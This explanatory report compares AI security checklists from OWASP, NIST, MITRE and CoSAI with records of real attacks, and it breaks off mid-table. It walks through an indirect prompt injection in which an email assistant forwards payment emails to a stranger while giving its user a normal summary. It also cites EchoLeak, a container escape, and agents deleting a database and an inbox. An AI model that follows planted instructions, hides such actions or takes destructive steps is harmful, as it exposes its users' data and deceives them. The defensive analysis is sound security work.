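# How well AI security checklists match the attacks seen in practice

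## AI security checklists and the attacks they are meant to stop

An AI security checklist is a published list of risks or recommended controls for software that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers use checklists to decide what to defend, and auditors and corporate buyers use them to decide what to ask about. The best known come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes its guidance for free. This guidance has no legal force, but auditors and large customers treat it as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents. Other checklists come from the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association) and vendors such as Google.

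A checklist helps only to the extent that it matches what attackers do. Judging the match takes some knowledge of how the software works, because the attack OWASP ranks first exploits the way a language model takes in text and doesn't require a programming mistake.

### How LLM applications and agents work

An LLM application is software that sends text to a model and uses the output. The text usually comes from several sources. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user types a request. The application adds any other material the task needs, such as a web page, a customer record or a batch of emails, and joins all of it into one long input. The model processes this input as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and generates its answer by predicting one token at a time.

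An agent is an LLM application in which the model also chooses actions for the application's code to carry out. The developer supplies descriptions of tools, which are functions the model can call to send an email, query a database or run code. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the details, ordinary code runs that tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the same loop of repeated calls, in which earlier outputs steer later ones. The model itself only produces text, and the code acts on it with whatever access the developer or the user has granted. A developer can therefore enforce a hard limit in that code, whatever the model produces.

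### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Developers of older software faced a similar problem and mostly solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form, and poorly written code passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry separately so that the database cannot run the entry as a command. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes an older case. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. AT&T ended that in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel.

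In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model does not distinguish internally between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. If a recruiter's screening tool gives a model a CV with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, nothing in the model's construction marks that text as content rather than an instruction. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as the CV, and the attacker has no access to the system.

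Developers can defend against prompt injection by labelling the untrusted parts of the input, training models to give the developer's instructions more weight, or scanning for suspicious text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. They make a successful attack less likely, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers have to plan for the model to be confused at some point.

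### An email assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose an employee, Mara, has an AI assistant that can search, read and send email from her work account. A stranger sends her a message and writes part of it for the assistant, telling it to find emails about payments and forward them to an outside address.

Mara asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application combines the developer's instructions, her request and the new messages, including the stranger's, into one input. The stranger's text misleads the model into producing a request to search the mailbox for payment details. The application runs the search because the assistant is allowed to search. The results go back into the input, and the model produces a request to send them to the address in the stranger's message, which the application also runs. The model then writes an ordinary summary that gives Mara no sign of the attack.

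The attacker stole no password and installed no malicious software. The application allowed every action, and the message reached the mail server from Mara's own account. OWASP uses almost the same scenario in its 2025 text. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes a similar weakness in a real product, Microsoft's Copilot assistant, called EchoLeak. In the slides' account, an attacker plants instructions in an email thread and a user later asks Copilot to summarise it. Copilot then uses the user's own permissions to send earlier messages and attachments out of the organisation, without the user clicking on anything.

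OWASP lists three ways to stop the attack. The developer can choose a mail tool that has no sending function. The company can give the assistant read-only access to the mailbox, so that the mail service refuses any attempt to send. The application can also hold every draft until Mara presses "send" herself. OWASP also suggests capping the number of messages the assistant can send, but says only that this would reduce the damage.

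### Four kinds of document

Someone responsible for Mara's assistant could consult risk lists, attack catalogues, control catalogues, or governance and vendor guides, each of which helps in a different way.

Risk lists rank what can go wrong. The current edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Its ten entries appear below in the published order, taken from *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* by the project's two leads (Lambros and Wilson, 2026). The ranking combines a vote among practitioners with a count of public records, and gives the vote three times the weight.

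| 2026 | Entry | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel, including logs and tool calls | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Tampered or substituted models, data and components from third parties | 3 |
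| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Manipulated data that plants biases or hidden triggers in a model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, degrades the service or lets an outsider clone the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False or unsupported output credible enough for a person or program to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Extraction of the system prompt, tool descriptions or internal policy text | 7 |
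| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that picks which stored text the model sees | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Model output that reaches a browser, database or other program unchecked | 5 |

In 2025, entry 8 was called "system prompt leakage" and had a narrower scope. OWASP now advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the hidden context, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it, SC Media reports. Respan points out that the reordering also changed the meaning of the code LLM06, from excessive agency in 2025 to unbounded consumption now. An audit finding that cites the code without the year is now ambiguous.

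OWASP keeps a second list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it announced in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give the entries in this order:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
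8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

Some of these have no counterpart in the LLM list. "Cascading failures" covers a single fault that spreads through a chain of agents. "Human-agent trust exploitation" covers confident but misleading explanations that get a person to approve something harmful. According to Respan, OWASP separates the two lists by whether the model is a component inside an application or an actor with tools and memory. Mara's assistant is both, and OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases.

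Attack catalogues sort the same risks by what the attacker does. The main one is MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of tactics (an attacker's aims), techniques (the ways to reach them), case studies and countermeasures. It is a narrower companion to ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacker behaviour that security teams use for ordinary networks. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's review of technologies, recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone might attack its system. ATLAS gives the team a shared vocabulary, and in Thoughtworks' experience, teams that lack a shared vocabulary overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

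ATLAS grows fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. That technique count probably includes sub-techniques, but the number of case studies has risen by more than two-thirds. A buyer can therefore learn little from a product's claim of "full ATLAS coverage" without knowing which version it refers to. Since the September 2025 update, ATLAS has also graded each technique by the evidence behind it. The grades include "feasible", which means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "demonstrated". Cunningham (2026) lists a filter for these grades among MITRE's more recent additions, so readers can now separate laboratory results from better-attested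 techniques.

Control catalogues list measures for defenders to put in place. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, for example, is a table of control objectives that an organisation can assess itself against. NIST already maintains a large general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is now writing "overlays" for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, tailored from a general baseline to a particular use. NIST proposes separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents, among other uses. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year and to finalise the whole series in 2027. On that timetable, anyone securing Mara's assistant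 in 2026 has to do so without a final NIST overlay for agents.

A single control in a catalogue can be very broad. One in OWASP's *1. General controls*, part of its AI Exchange, calls for a security programme that includes AI and covers each system's whole life. This is sensible, and an auditor can ask for the paperwork, but a company could meet the requirement fully and still let Mara's assistant send mail to strangers.

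Governance guides deal mostly with who is responsible and how an organisation should manage risk over time. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the standard American example. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a vendor's equivalent, more focused on security. The British government has issued a code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and ETSI, a European standards body, maintains a related standard of baseline requirements. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the British code, which he says is now part of the ETSI standard. David C arranges his advice on prompt injection to fit that standard (in the version numbered TS 104 223), under headings such as developer awareness, secure design and monitoring. The headings would suit almost any software, and the parts that would help Mara are what he adds beneath them.

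### Incidents, vulnerabilities and test results

Comparing these documents with real attacks requires a definition of "real attack", and public accounts use the term loosely. An incident is an event that harmed a real person or system, or in which someone entered a real system. A disclosed vulnerability is a weakness that somebody has made public, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Many of these have a number in CVE, the public register of software flaws. A red-team finding is a weakness that people or programs found by attacking a system, with permission, to test it.

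The same attack path through Mara's mailbox could produce a red-team finding, a disclosed vulnerability or an incident. If her employer hires testers and they get the assistant to forward a planted file, they have a red-team finding. If the product's maker then publishes a warning and a fix, the flaw becomes a disclosed vulnerability. If a thief uses it to steal real invoices, that is an incident. The red-team finding proves that the attack can work, at least under test conditions. The vulnerability record shows that the flaw existed in a product people use. Only the incident shows that somebody outside a test found the attack worth carrying out, or that the system did harm on its own.

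OWASP's material tends to mix real incidents with demonstrations and disclosed vulnerabilities. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named case to most of the agentic entries and describe them all as the lived experience of early adopters. In one case, a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database, causing real losses. In another, the security firm Positive Security demonstrated that a web page could lead the agent Auto-GPT to run hostile code and break out of its container. A third, EchoLeak, is a disclosed vulnerability. All three are good reasons to worry, but they are not all attacks on adopters.

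In the press release for its new LLM list, OWASP (2026) says that the edition draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Of the 6,639 records in that collection that Lambros and Wilson sorted into categories, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, a register of harms and controversies involving AI. So about 95% of the "incidents" are entries in vulnerability databases. Attackers may have exploited some of those flaws, but a database entry does not show that they did.

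### Coverage, priority, specificity and effectiveness

Security advice can succeed or fail on four separate tests. Coverage is whether the checklist names the attack. Priority is whether it ranks the attack as high as the record of real attacks warrants. Specificity is whether a developer can follow the advice and a second person can check that it was done. Effectiveness is whether following the advice stops the attack. The four tests can give very different results, as they do for Mara's assistant.

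The OWASP lists do well on coverage. Prompt injection and excessive agency both describe what happened to her, as does agent goal hijack in the agentic list. Coverage is the easiest test to pass, since a broad enough heading will include nearly anything. OWASP's prompt injection entry now also covers instructions hidden in images and audio files. But a company can have every entry on its risk register and still lose the invoices, because naming an attack doesn't stop it.

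It is harder to judge whether the checklists rank risks in the right order. OWASP puts prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that a ranking by raw counts of public records would leave it outside the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count can't confirm it, because there would be few records whether the attack was rare or well defended against. For Mara's employer, the rank of excessive agency matters more, because that entry includes the fixes that would have kept her mail inside the company. It ranked sixth until August 2026, so a team working down the 2025 list from the top would have dealt with supply chains, poisoning and output handling first.

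Advice varies widely in how specific it is. A developer can follow "Connect the assistant to the mailbox with read-only access" in an afternoon, and a reviewer can check the account settings to see whether it was done. Sotiropoulos's slide of key mitigations recommends hardening inputs with "intent firewalls" and "prompt sanitisation". A slide has little room for detail, but two competent teams could follow that recommendation, build quite different things and both report that they had complied.

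Specific advice can also fail. Suppose a checklist told developers to block any email containing a phrase typical of prompt injection. A developer could install the filter and an auditor could confirm that it blocks a test message, but an attacker could get past it by rewording the message. David C warns against such filters because the possible rewordings are endless. It is just as common for advice to be too general to check. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's central recommendation for 2026 is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and reach when that happens. An assistant designed this way would probably have kept Mara's invoices safe. But the recommendation doesn't include a setting to change or anything for an auditor to inspect, so a team could agree with it and still leave the send function switched on.

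Read-only access passes both tests for this theft, but if the assistant also has a tool that contacts outside websites, data might leave that way. OWASP separately advises removing any such tool that the task does not need. The stranger's text could also still distort the summary Mara reads, and the assistant can no longer answer her mail, which may be why she wanted one. Holding each draft for her approval would let it keep writing replies, but the protection then depends on Mara reading every draft, even when there are dozens on a busy day. A cap on outgoing messages does little here because the theft needed only one message.

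David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger cannot send mail from Mara's account, so the assistant could not either while a stranger's message was in its input. This would have stopped the theft at the first search. But the rule is demanding for developers, who must track whose words are in the input at every step, and in a working mailbox some of those words nearly always come from a stranger.

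## Whether the advice is specific enough to follow and check

A specific recommendation makes clear who should act, what they have to do and how an outsider can check whether they did it. The rule that a model should have no more privileges than the people whose text it is reading is hard to implement, but a developer can tell what it requires. Much security advice is too vague for that.

"The mail administrator sets the assistant's account to read-only" meets all of these conditions, while "Ensure that the assistant handles email securely" meets none. Most published advice falls between the two, and researchers have tried to measure how much of it a reader could act on.

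### A count of 1,013 pieces of security advice

*Security Best Practices* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) studies advice on securing internet-connected devices such as cameras, door locks and light bulbs. It distinguishes an outcome, the state somebody wants to reach, from a practice, a specific means of reaching it. For example, a strong password is an outcome, and enforcing a minimum length of eight characters is an action that partly achieves it. The paper calls a practice actionable if it involves a known, unambiguous sequence of steps that its intended readers understand how to carry out.

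Under this definition, whether a text is actionable depends on the reader. Few people except those who write encryption libraries can use the full specification of an encryption algorithm. A recommendation can also be actionable if it points to another document that contains the steps. But it has to do more than name a technique. "Endpoints must always use standard cryptographic algorithms" is not actionable because the reader still has to work out which algorithms to use and how to set them up.

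The three researchers applied the definition to a collection that the British government had compiled from 69 documents by 49 organisations, including Microsoft and the EU's cybersecurity agency. After they removed exact duplicates, it held 1,013 items. They first tried sorting items directly into six categories, but two of them working separately agreed on only 30 to 40% of a test set. They then built a decision tree of 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the item is clear and reasonably focused, whether it is more about a desired outcome than how to achieve it, and whether it describes or implies steps. In a final trial on 20 items, pairs of coders agreed between 65% and 80% of the time, under a rule that counted some near misses as agreement. One of the three then coded the whole collection.

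Only 320 items, or 32%, were coded as actionable. Most of those required a security expert, and an ordinary user could follow only three. The coder labelled 259 items "not useful", usually because they were unclear or combined several subjects. One item explained what a network firewall is but didn't include an instruction to install one. Barrera and colleagues also applied their definition of actionable to the 13 guidelines that the British government had drawn from this kind of material and presented as "practical steps". Only the ban on default passwords met it.

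The 32% depends a good deal on one coder's judgment. The coding rule favored the advice, since an item with two plausible labels counted as actionable if either label did. In a follow-up, *A Close Look at a Systematic Method* (2022), the same researchers examined their method and named consistency between coders as something to improve. Ordinary users may also find more of the advice actionable than researchers do. Barrera and colleagues cite a study by Redmiles and others in which users considered most of the security advice they saw actionable, but had more trouble telling which parts of it mattered most. The 32% also describes device advice from 2022 or earlier, so it isn't a score for OWASP or NIST.

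The study by Barrera and colleagues shows that advice can be easy to follow but impossible to check, or the reverse. A programmer can easily add a random string of at least 32 bits to each password before scrambling it for storage, but an inspector who sees only the scrambled result can't tell whether that happened. A rule that manufacturers must remove the previous owner's personal data when a device changes hands gives no method, but an inspector can check it by looking for blank memory. Barrera and colleagues would not call the data rule a practice, but they accept that a verifiable outcome may serve just as well if readers can work out how to achieve it.

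### An audit of three AI frameworks

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) audited three AI guidance documents for gaps of this kind: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The UK and EU documents were never meant as security standards, but the team chose all three partly because organisations rely on such frameworks as security standards.

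Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded every "security concern", meaning any recommendation that could weaken security if implemented as written. They gave each concern a cause, a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset that favoured the most serious concerns, and the team kept a concern only if at least three experts accepted it.

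About two-thirds of the 136 concerns on the researchers' final list are about specificity. In 60 of them, the researchers thought the document left out instructions that a reader would need, and in another 33 they found the wording ambiguous. In the NIST document, they objected to "acceptable limits", which has no definition, and to "regular tracking", which has no frequency or method.

Their main measure is the compliance-security gap percentage:

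gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns found) × 100

| Document | Concerns found | Rated high or extremely high | Gap as published | Gap worked out from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| EU's ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80.00% | 63.3% |

The published percentages don't match the paper's counts, and its discussion section gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%. One summary table also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI, so the counts above follow the detailed text. Percentages calculated from those counts are nearly equal for the three documents, so there is little reason to believe the UK toolkit is the worst of them.

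The name of the measure is also misleading. Madhavan and colleagues describe the NIST result as the share of identified risks that the framework leaves unaddressed, but the formula counts only the auditors' objections, not the risks the framework handles well. A document whose only flaw was serious would therefore score 100%, twice the score of a document with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones.

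A lot therefore depends on the auditors' judgment. They agreed closely about what counted as a concern, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the list is unlikely to reflect one reader's personal complaints. But the ratings for probability and severity are also opinions, and the percentage depends entirely on them. The experts' review led the team to drop 12 concerns, nine of them about NIST, mostly because a competent specialist could manage without further instruction. In one case, the researchers had judged the UK toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce, but after talking to the experts they accepted that a written record of the consultation would be enough proof.

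The paper pairs its concerns with well-known failures, such as the Anthem data breach of 2015 and the Cloudbleed leak of 2017. These happened before NIST published its framework in 2023, so they can only be analogies. The audit is decent evidence that experienced readers repeatedly find places in these documents where they would have to guess, but it can't show how insecure a company that follows the documents would be.

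Some practitioners have the same complaint about NIST. CoSAI is an industry coalition whose contributors include staff of Google, Amazon, Cisco and IBM. Its *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) says that organisations following NIST's guidance understand which risks they face but often struggle with what to do about them. The paper is more positive about OWASP's LLM list because the list puts actionable guidance ahead of complete coverage.

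### Five current recommendations

OWASP promises "actionable mitigations" in its 2026 list. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide to the new edition by the training company HackerDNA, describes the list's measure against prompt injection. Before deployment, a team checks the agent for what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three is at risk, and removing any one of them blocks the most damaging attacks.

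The table shows the answers to the same questions for this measure and four others. The verdicts are this report's own, and a specialist might rate some of the measures more favorably.

| Recommendation | Who acts | What they do | How an outsider could tell | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: check for the "lethal trifecta" (OWASP 2026, via HackerDNA) | Whoever approves the design | Remove private data, untrusted content or outside communication | List the agent's tools and data sources and look for all three | Followable and checkable |
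| Tools and permissions: "Minimize extensions" (OWASP, 2025 text) | The developer | Remove tools the task doesn't need | Compare the tools with a written description of the task | Followable, but checkable only if someone wrote the description |
| Retire a third-party component that "exceeds risk tolerances" (NIST, quoted by Madhavan and colleagues) | The organisation using it | Stop using the component at some point | Only against a limit the organisation has set for itself | Neither, until somebody sets the limit |
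| Run a security programme that includes AI (OWASP's AI Exchange) | The organisation | Set up and maintain the programme | Ask for the paperwork | Checkable on paper, with little for a developer to follow |
| "Implement dynamic authorization that adjusts based on data sensitivity and decision impact" (CoSAI) | Engineers who manage access | Make permissions vary, by rules they write themselves | Only against those rules | Followable by a specialist who can fill in the rules |

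The trifecta check is specific enough to follow because it examines the agent's design and doesn't require a way to prevent prompt injection. HackerDNA reports that OWASP begins its prevention advice by conceding that no reliable way exists. Barrera and colleagues don't count a recommendation as a practice if how to achieve it is still an open research problem, so "prevent prompt injection" would fail their test. Mara's assistant reads her private mail, takes in messages from strangers and can send replies, and a reviewer could learn all of this from its list of tools. The reviewer does have to know what counts as communicating. HackerDNA includes displaying material fetched from elsewhere, which someone looking only for a "send" function would miss.

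OWASP's example of excessive permissions is specific enough to check. A tool that should only read from a database connects through an account that can also change, add and delete records. A database administrator can find this fault by listing the account's rights. Deciding which tools the task needs is harder, because a developer can justify almost any tool if nobody has written down what the assistant is for. According to Respan, OWASP also recommends in the 2026 edition that privileged calls pass through a policy engine, which is ordinary code that rechecks the intent and the arguments before anything runs. Arguments are easy to check, since the code can compare an email's recipient with an approved list. Rechecking intent is harder because the code would need some record of what Mara had asked for, and it isn't obvious what that record should contain.

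The NIST phrase can't be checked if a company has never set a tolerance, because the company complies whether it keeps a leaky component or drops it. The phrase would be easy to apply if the company wrote down that it would stop using a supplier's model after one confirmed leak of customer data.

CoSAI's line sounds more technical than NIST's but leaves nearly as much open, including how many levels of sensitivity there are and what changes between them. Other lines in the same guide are better. They tell response teams to preserve the prompts and responses after an incident, which an investigator can confirm by asking for them. But the guide also advises readers to "establish clear accountability for AI-driven decisions", which could have come from any governance framework. Vendors can be vaguer still. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* urges security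 teams towards "continuous visibility and control across agents, tools, data and identities", and it is hard to say what would count as not following that advice.

Five lines are too few to rank five publishers, especially when a single document varies this much. But they suggest that technical wording is a poor indicator of whether anyone can follow the advice.

### The case for general wording

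Framework writers can reasonably reply that they keep the wording general on purpose. A hospital's records assistant and a shop's chatbot need different tools, approval steps and limits on error, so a document that prescribed one set for both would be wrong for at least one. Shostack and Stewart, in a book that Barrera and colleagues quote, describe best practices as "designed to be vague enough to apply in the general case". Detailed text also goes out of date faster, so Barrera and colleagues suggest keeping the finest details in linked documents, which publishers can revise without reissuing the main advice. NIST's planned overlays follow a similar logic. Madhavan and colleagues also partly agree. They don't accuse the frameworks of failing at their original purposes, and object mainly to organisations relying on them for security.

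Differences between deployments justify leaving the values in a recommendation blank much more than they justify leaving out the action. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that OWASP now calls for spending caps in its entry on unbounded consumption. OWASP can't know the right cap for a particular company, but any company can pick a figure, name the person who picked it and show that the service stops when spending reaches it. The NIST phrase would still suit both the hospital and the shop if it similarly required a named person to set the limit in writing and the organisation to keep a record of each component it has judged against that limit.

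This works less well when there is no accepted measure. A company can cap its spending in dollars, but if it sets a minimum score for resistance to prompt injection, the result will depend heavily on which attacks the testers try. An agent could pass one team's test and fail another's. General wording may be the honest choice in such cases, though the writers could say so, as OWASP reportedly does about prevention.

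### Whether companion guides supply the detail

The other part of the reply is that companion documents contain the detail. This has worked before. After the British government published its 13 guidelines for connected devices, ETSI used them as headings and wrote requirements under each. For example, a manufacturer that gives every device its own password must generate the passwords in a way that makes automated attacks harder. ETSI gives counter-examples, such as "password1" followed by "password2", or a password obviously connected to the device's network address. It has also published a separate document on how to confirm that a product conforms. Barrera and colleagues describe this sequence, and ETSI has since turned the British code on AI security into a standard in a similar way.

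OWASP's equivalent for agents began with the *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025), which complements an earlier document on threats. OWASP promised "concrete technical recommendations that builders and defenders can apply directly". Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance* lists the intended readers as AI engineers, software developers and security professionals, so the guide is clearer than most governance frameworks about who should act. Alvas, in *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide*, highlights its advice on secrets such as passwords and access keys. OWASP wants teams to plan for these from the design stage and avoid writing them into the code. A developer knows how to do that, and a reviewer can search the code for keys. Alvas runs a company that sells protection for such credentials and so has an interest in the subject,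 but the recommendation satisfies every question in the table.

OWASP has since released a second version, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*. According to OWASP's summary, it covers architecture, identity and access, protection while the agent is running, supply chains and assurance testing, for both single agents and groups of them. The general documents are least specific about access rules and testing, so the guide at least covers the right topics. Another recent OWASP guide, on data security, comes closer to advice a manager could check. OWASP says it sets out a rollout in stages of 90, 180 and 365 days, with indicators for measuring progress.

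OWASP's cross-references vary in how much practical detail they lead developers to. Respan notes that the entry on improper output handling refers readers directly to OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, which has roughly 350 specific, testable requirements. Barrera and colleagues accept this kind of pointer as a substitute for steps on the page. But the 2026 edition no longer has framework links under each entry. Invicti reports that a single appendix now maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the NIST framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The appendix will save time for compliance teams that have to show where a risk appears in another framework, but a developer who follows the mapping from excessive agency to NIST's framework may find only another general statement.

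The number of documents also makes the advice harder to follow. Besides the two Top 10 lists, OWASP now offers guides to securing agents, protecting data, testing AI systems and building MCP servers, along with a separate control standard for agents. CoSAI's contributors complain that when frameworks overlap, teams spend their time reconciling terms instead of building defences. A large bank can assign people to that work, but if Mara's employer has one developer looking after the assistant, that person may well read only the ten entries in the risk list. The advice to make the mailbox read-only has a good chance of reaching them because OWASP put it in that list.

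## What public records of attacks contain and leave out

Making Mara's mailbox read-only is worth the inconvenience if thieves do steal mail through AI assistants. A developer who wants to know how often that happens has to rely on public records, such as vulnerability databases, collections of news reports and the published casework of security firms. An attack can go unrecorded for reasons that arise at several stages, and the label on a recorded attack may not show how it worked.

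### From a theft to a database entry

Suppose the stranger's message works and the assistant forwards Mara's payment emails. A researcher can count the theft only after somebody detects it, recognises that the assistant was involved and decides to make it public, and a database's maintainers accept the report.

Detection may come late, because the assistant's summary gave Mara no sign of trouble. Her employer might learn of the theft only when a supplier queries a forged invoice months later, and by then the logs may be gone. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026), which introduces the annual report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, describes conventional break-ins in which intruders stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Companies that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't see how such intruders got in. To reconstruct the theft from Mara, an investigator would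 also need the text the model read, which a mail server's log of outgoing messages doesn't contain.

Even with good mail logs, the investigator sees Mara's own account sending the messages. They might reasonably guess that the password was stolen and record the case as an account takeover. *Position*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, cites research in which practitioners seemed to classify attacks by damage rather than method. For example, a thief can steal a model by copying its file, or by querying it many times and training an imitation on the answers, but a company needs different defences against each.

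A label can also name the AI technique without giving other details of the attack. The Pwnie Awards, the security industry's annual prizes, gave "Most Epic Fail" to an "Instagram account takeover via Meta AI prompt injection", according to Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026). Another editor could file the same event under account takeover, or under excessive agency if the assistant could change accounts.

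Next, somebody has to decide to disclose. Nobody is obliged to request a CVE number, and Bieringer and colleagues note that the system depends on voluntary, unpaid work. But since 11 September 2026, when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has said that its manufacturer must warn the national response team within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours (Constantin, 2026). Fines go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The law covers products, not how a customer deploys an agent. If Mara's employer gave a sound product more access than it needed, the maker may have no exploited vulnerability to report. The warnings also go to the authorities, so they don't automatically become public.

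A vendor can also decide that a finding isn't a vulnerability. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, a running list kept by the security company PointGuard AI, includes a test from October 2026 in which hidden instructions in a public code repository led ChatGPT to plant a secret-stealing workflow in a private one. The researcher extracted a test secret without the user approving anything. OpenAI closed the report as out of scope, so the finding is unlikely to get a CVE number.

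At the last step, a database's editors apply their own rules for what to include, and they have more and more cases to review. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) describes the resulting stress on the systems that track them. If Mara's case got this far, it would probably become one line with one category, which would omit much of what a developer could learn from it.

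### What the main records admit

The main records don't count the same thing, so their totals can't be compared directly.

| Record | What gets in | What one entry stands for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Flaws in products, exploited or not | One flaw, however many victims | Unsafe deployments of sound products |
| GitHub advisories | Flaws in software packages, mostly open source | One flaw, sometimes without a CVE number | Hosted services and closed products |
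| AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database | Harms and controversies, largely from news coverage | One event or dispute | How an attacker got in, and whatever journalists didn't cover |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Selected attacks and research exercises | One worked example | How often the attack happens |
| OWASP's quarterly roundups | Selected incidents and technical disclosures | One case | Everything the editors didn't select |
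| Incident-response reports | A firm's own cases, plus intelligence and test results | Often no separate entry | Organisations that didn't hire the firm |

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents as they stood in June 2025. The smallest was the set of ATLAS case studies, with 31. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, had more than 1,000 entries, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor had more than 4,500. Both draw on research papers and media reports. Only one of the nine, an academic collection of 32 cases, used anonymous reports. Such reports could include cases that companies would never announce, but they are hard for others to check.

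A large database of AI harms may contain few attacks. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* gives examples from the AI Incident Database. In one, a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person was fined. In another, somebody allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make a trading agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. Each counts as one AI incident, but a developer can learn about attackers only from the second. The database's editors also depend on what outsiders could establish, as the words "alleged" and "purported" in the second incident's headline show.

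ATLAS marks each case study as an incident or an exercise. MITRE selects the case studies to illustrate techniques, so an increase in their number doesn't mean that attacks are increasing at the same rate.

### OWASP's quarterly roundups

OWASP's roundups come closest to a regular digest of attacks on LLM applications. In an earlier edition, OWASP (2025) said that entries come from online sources and from reports that anyone can submit through a form, and that the list covers both documented exploits and research that uncovered vulnerabilities.

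The first edition of 2026 describes eight cases. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* covers three of them, and Claw Times, a news site about AI agents, lists all eight. In that list, only the Flowise case has a CVE number.

| Case | What happened | Who was behind it | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies | A breach exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data | Attackers using Claude and ChatGPT as tools | No |
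| OpenClaw, a personal agent | The agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox | No attacker | No |
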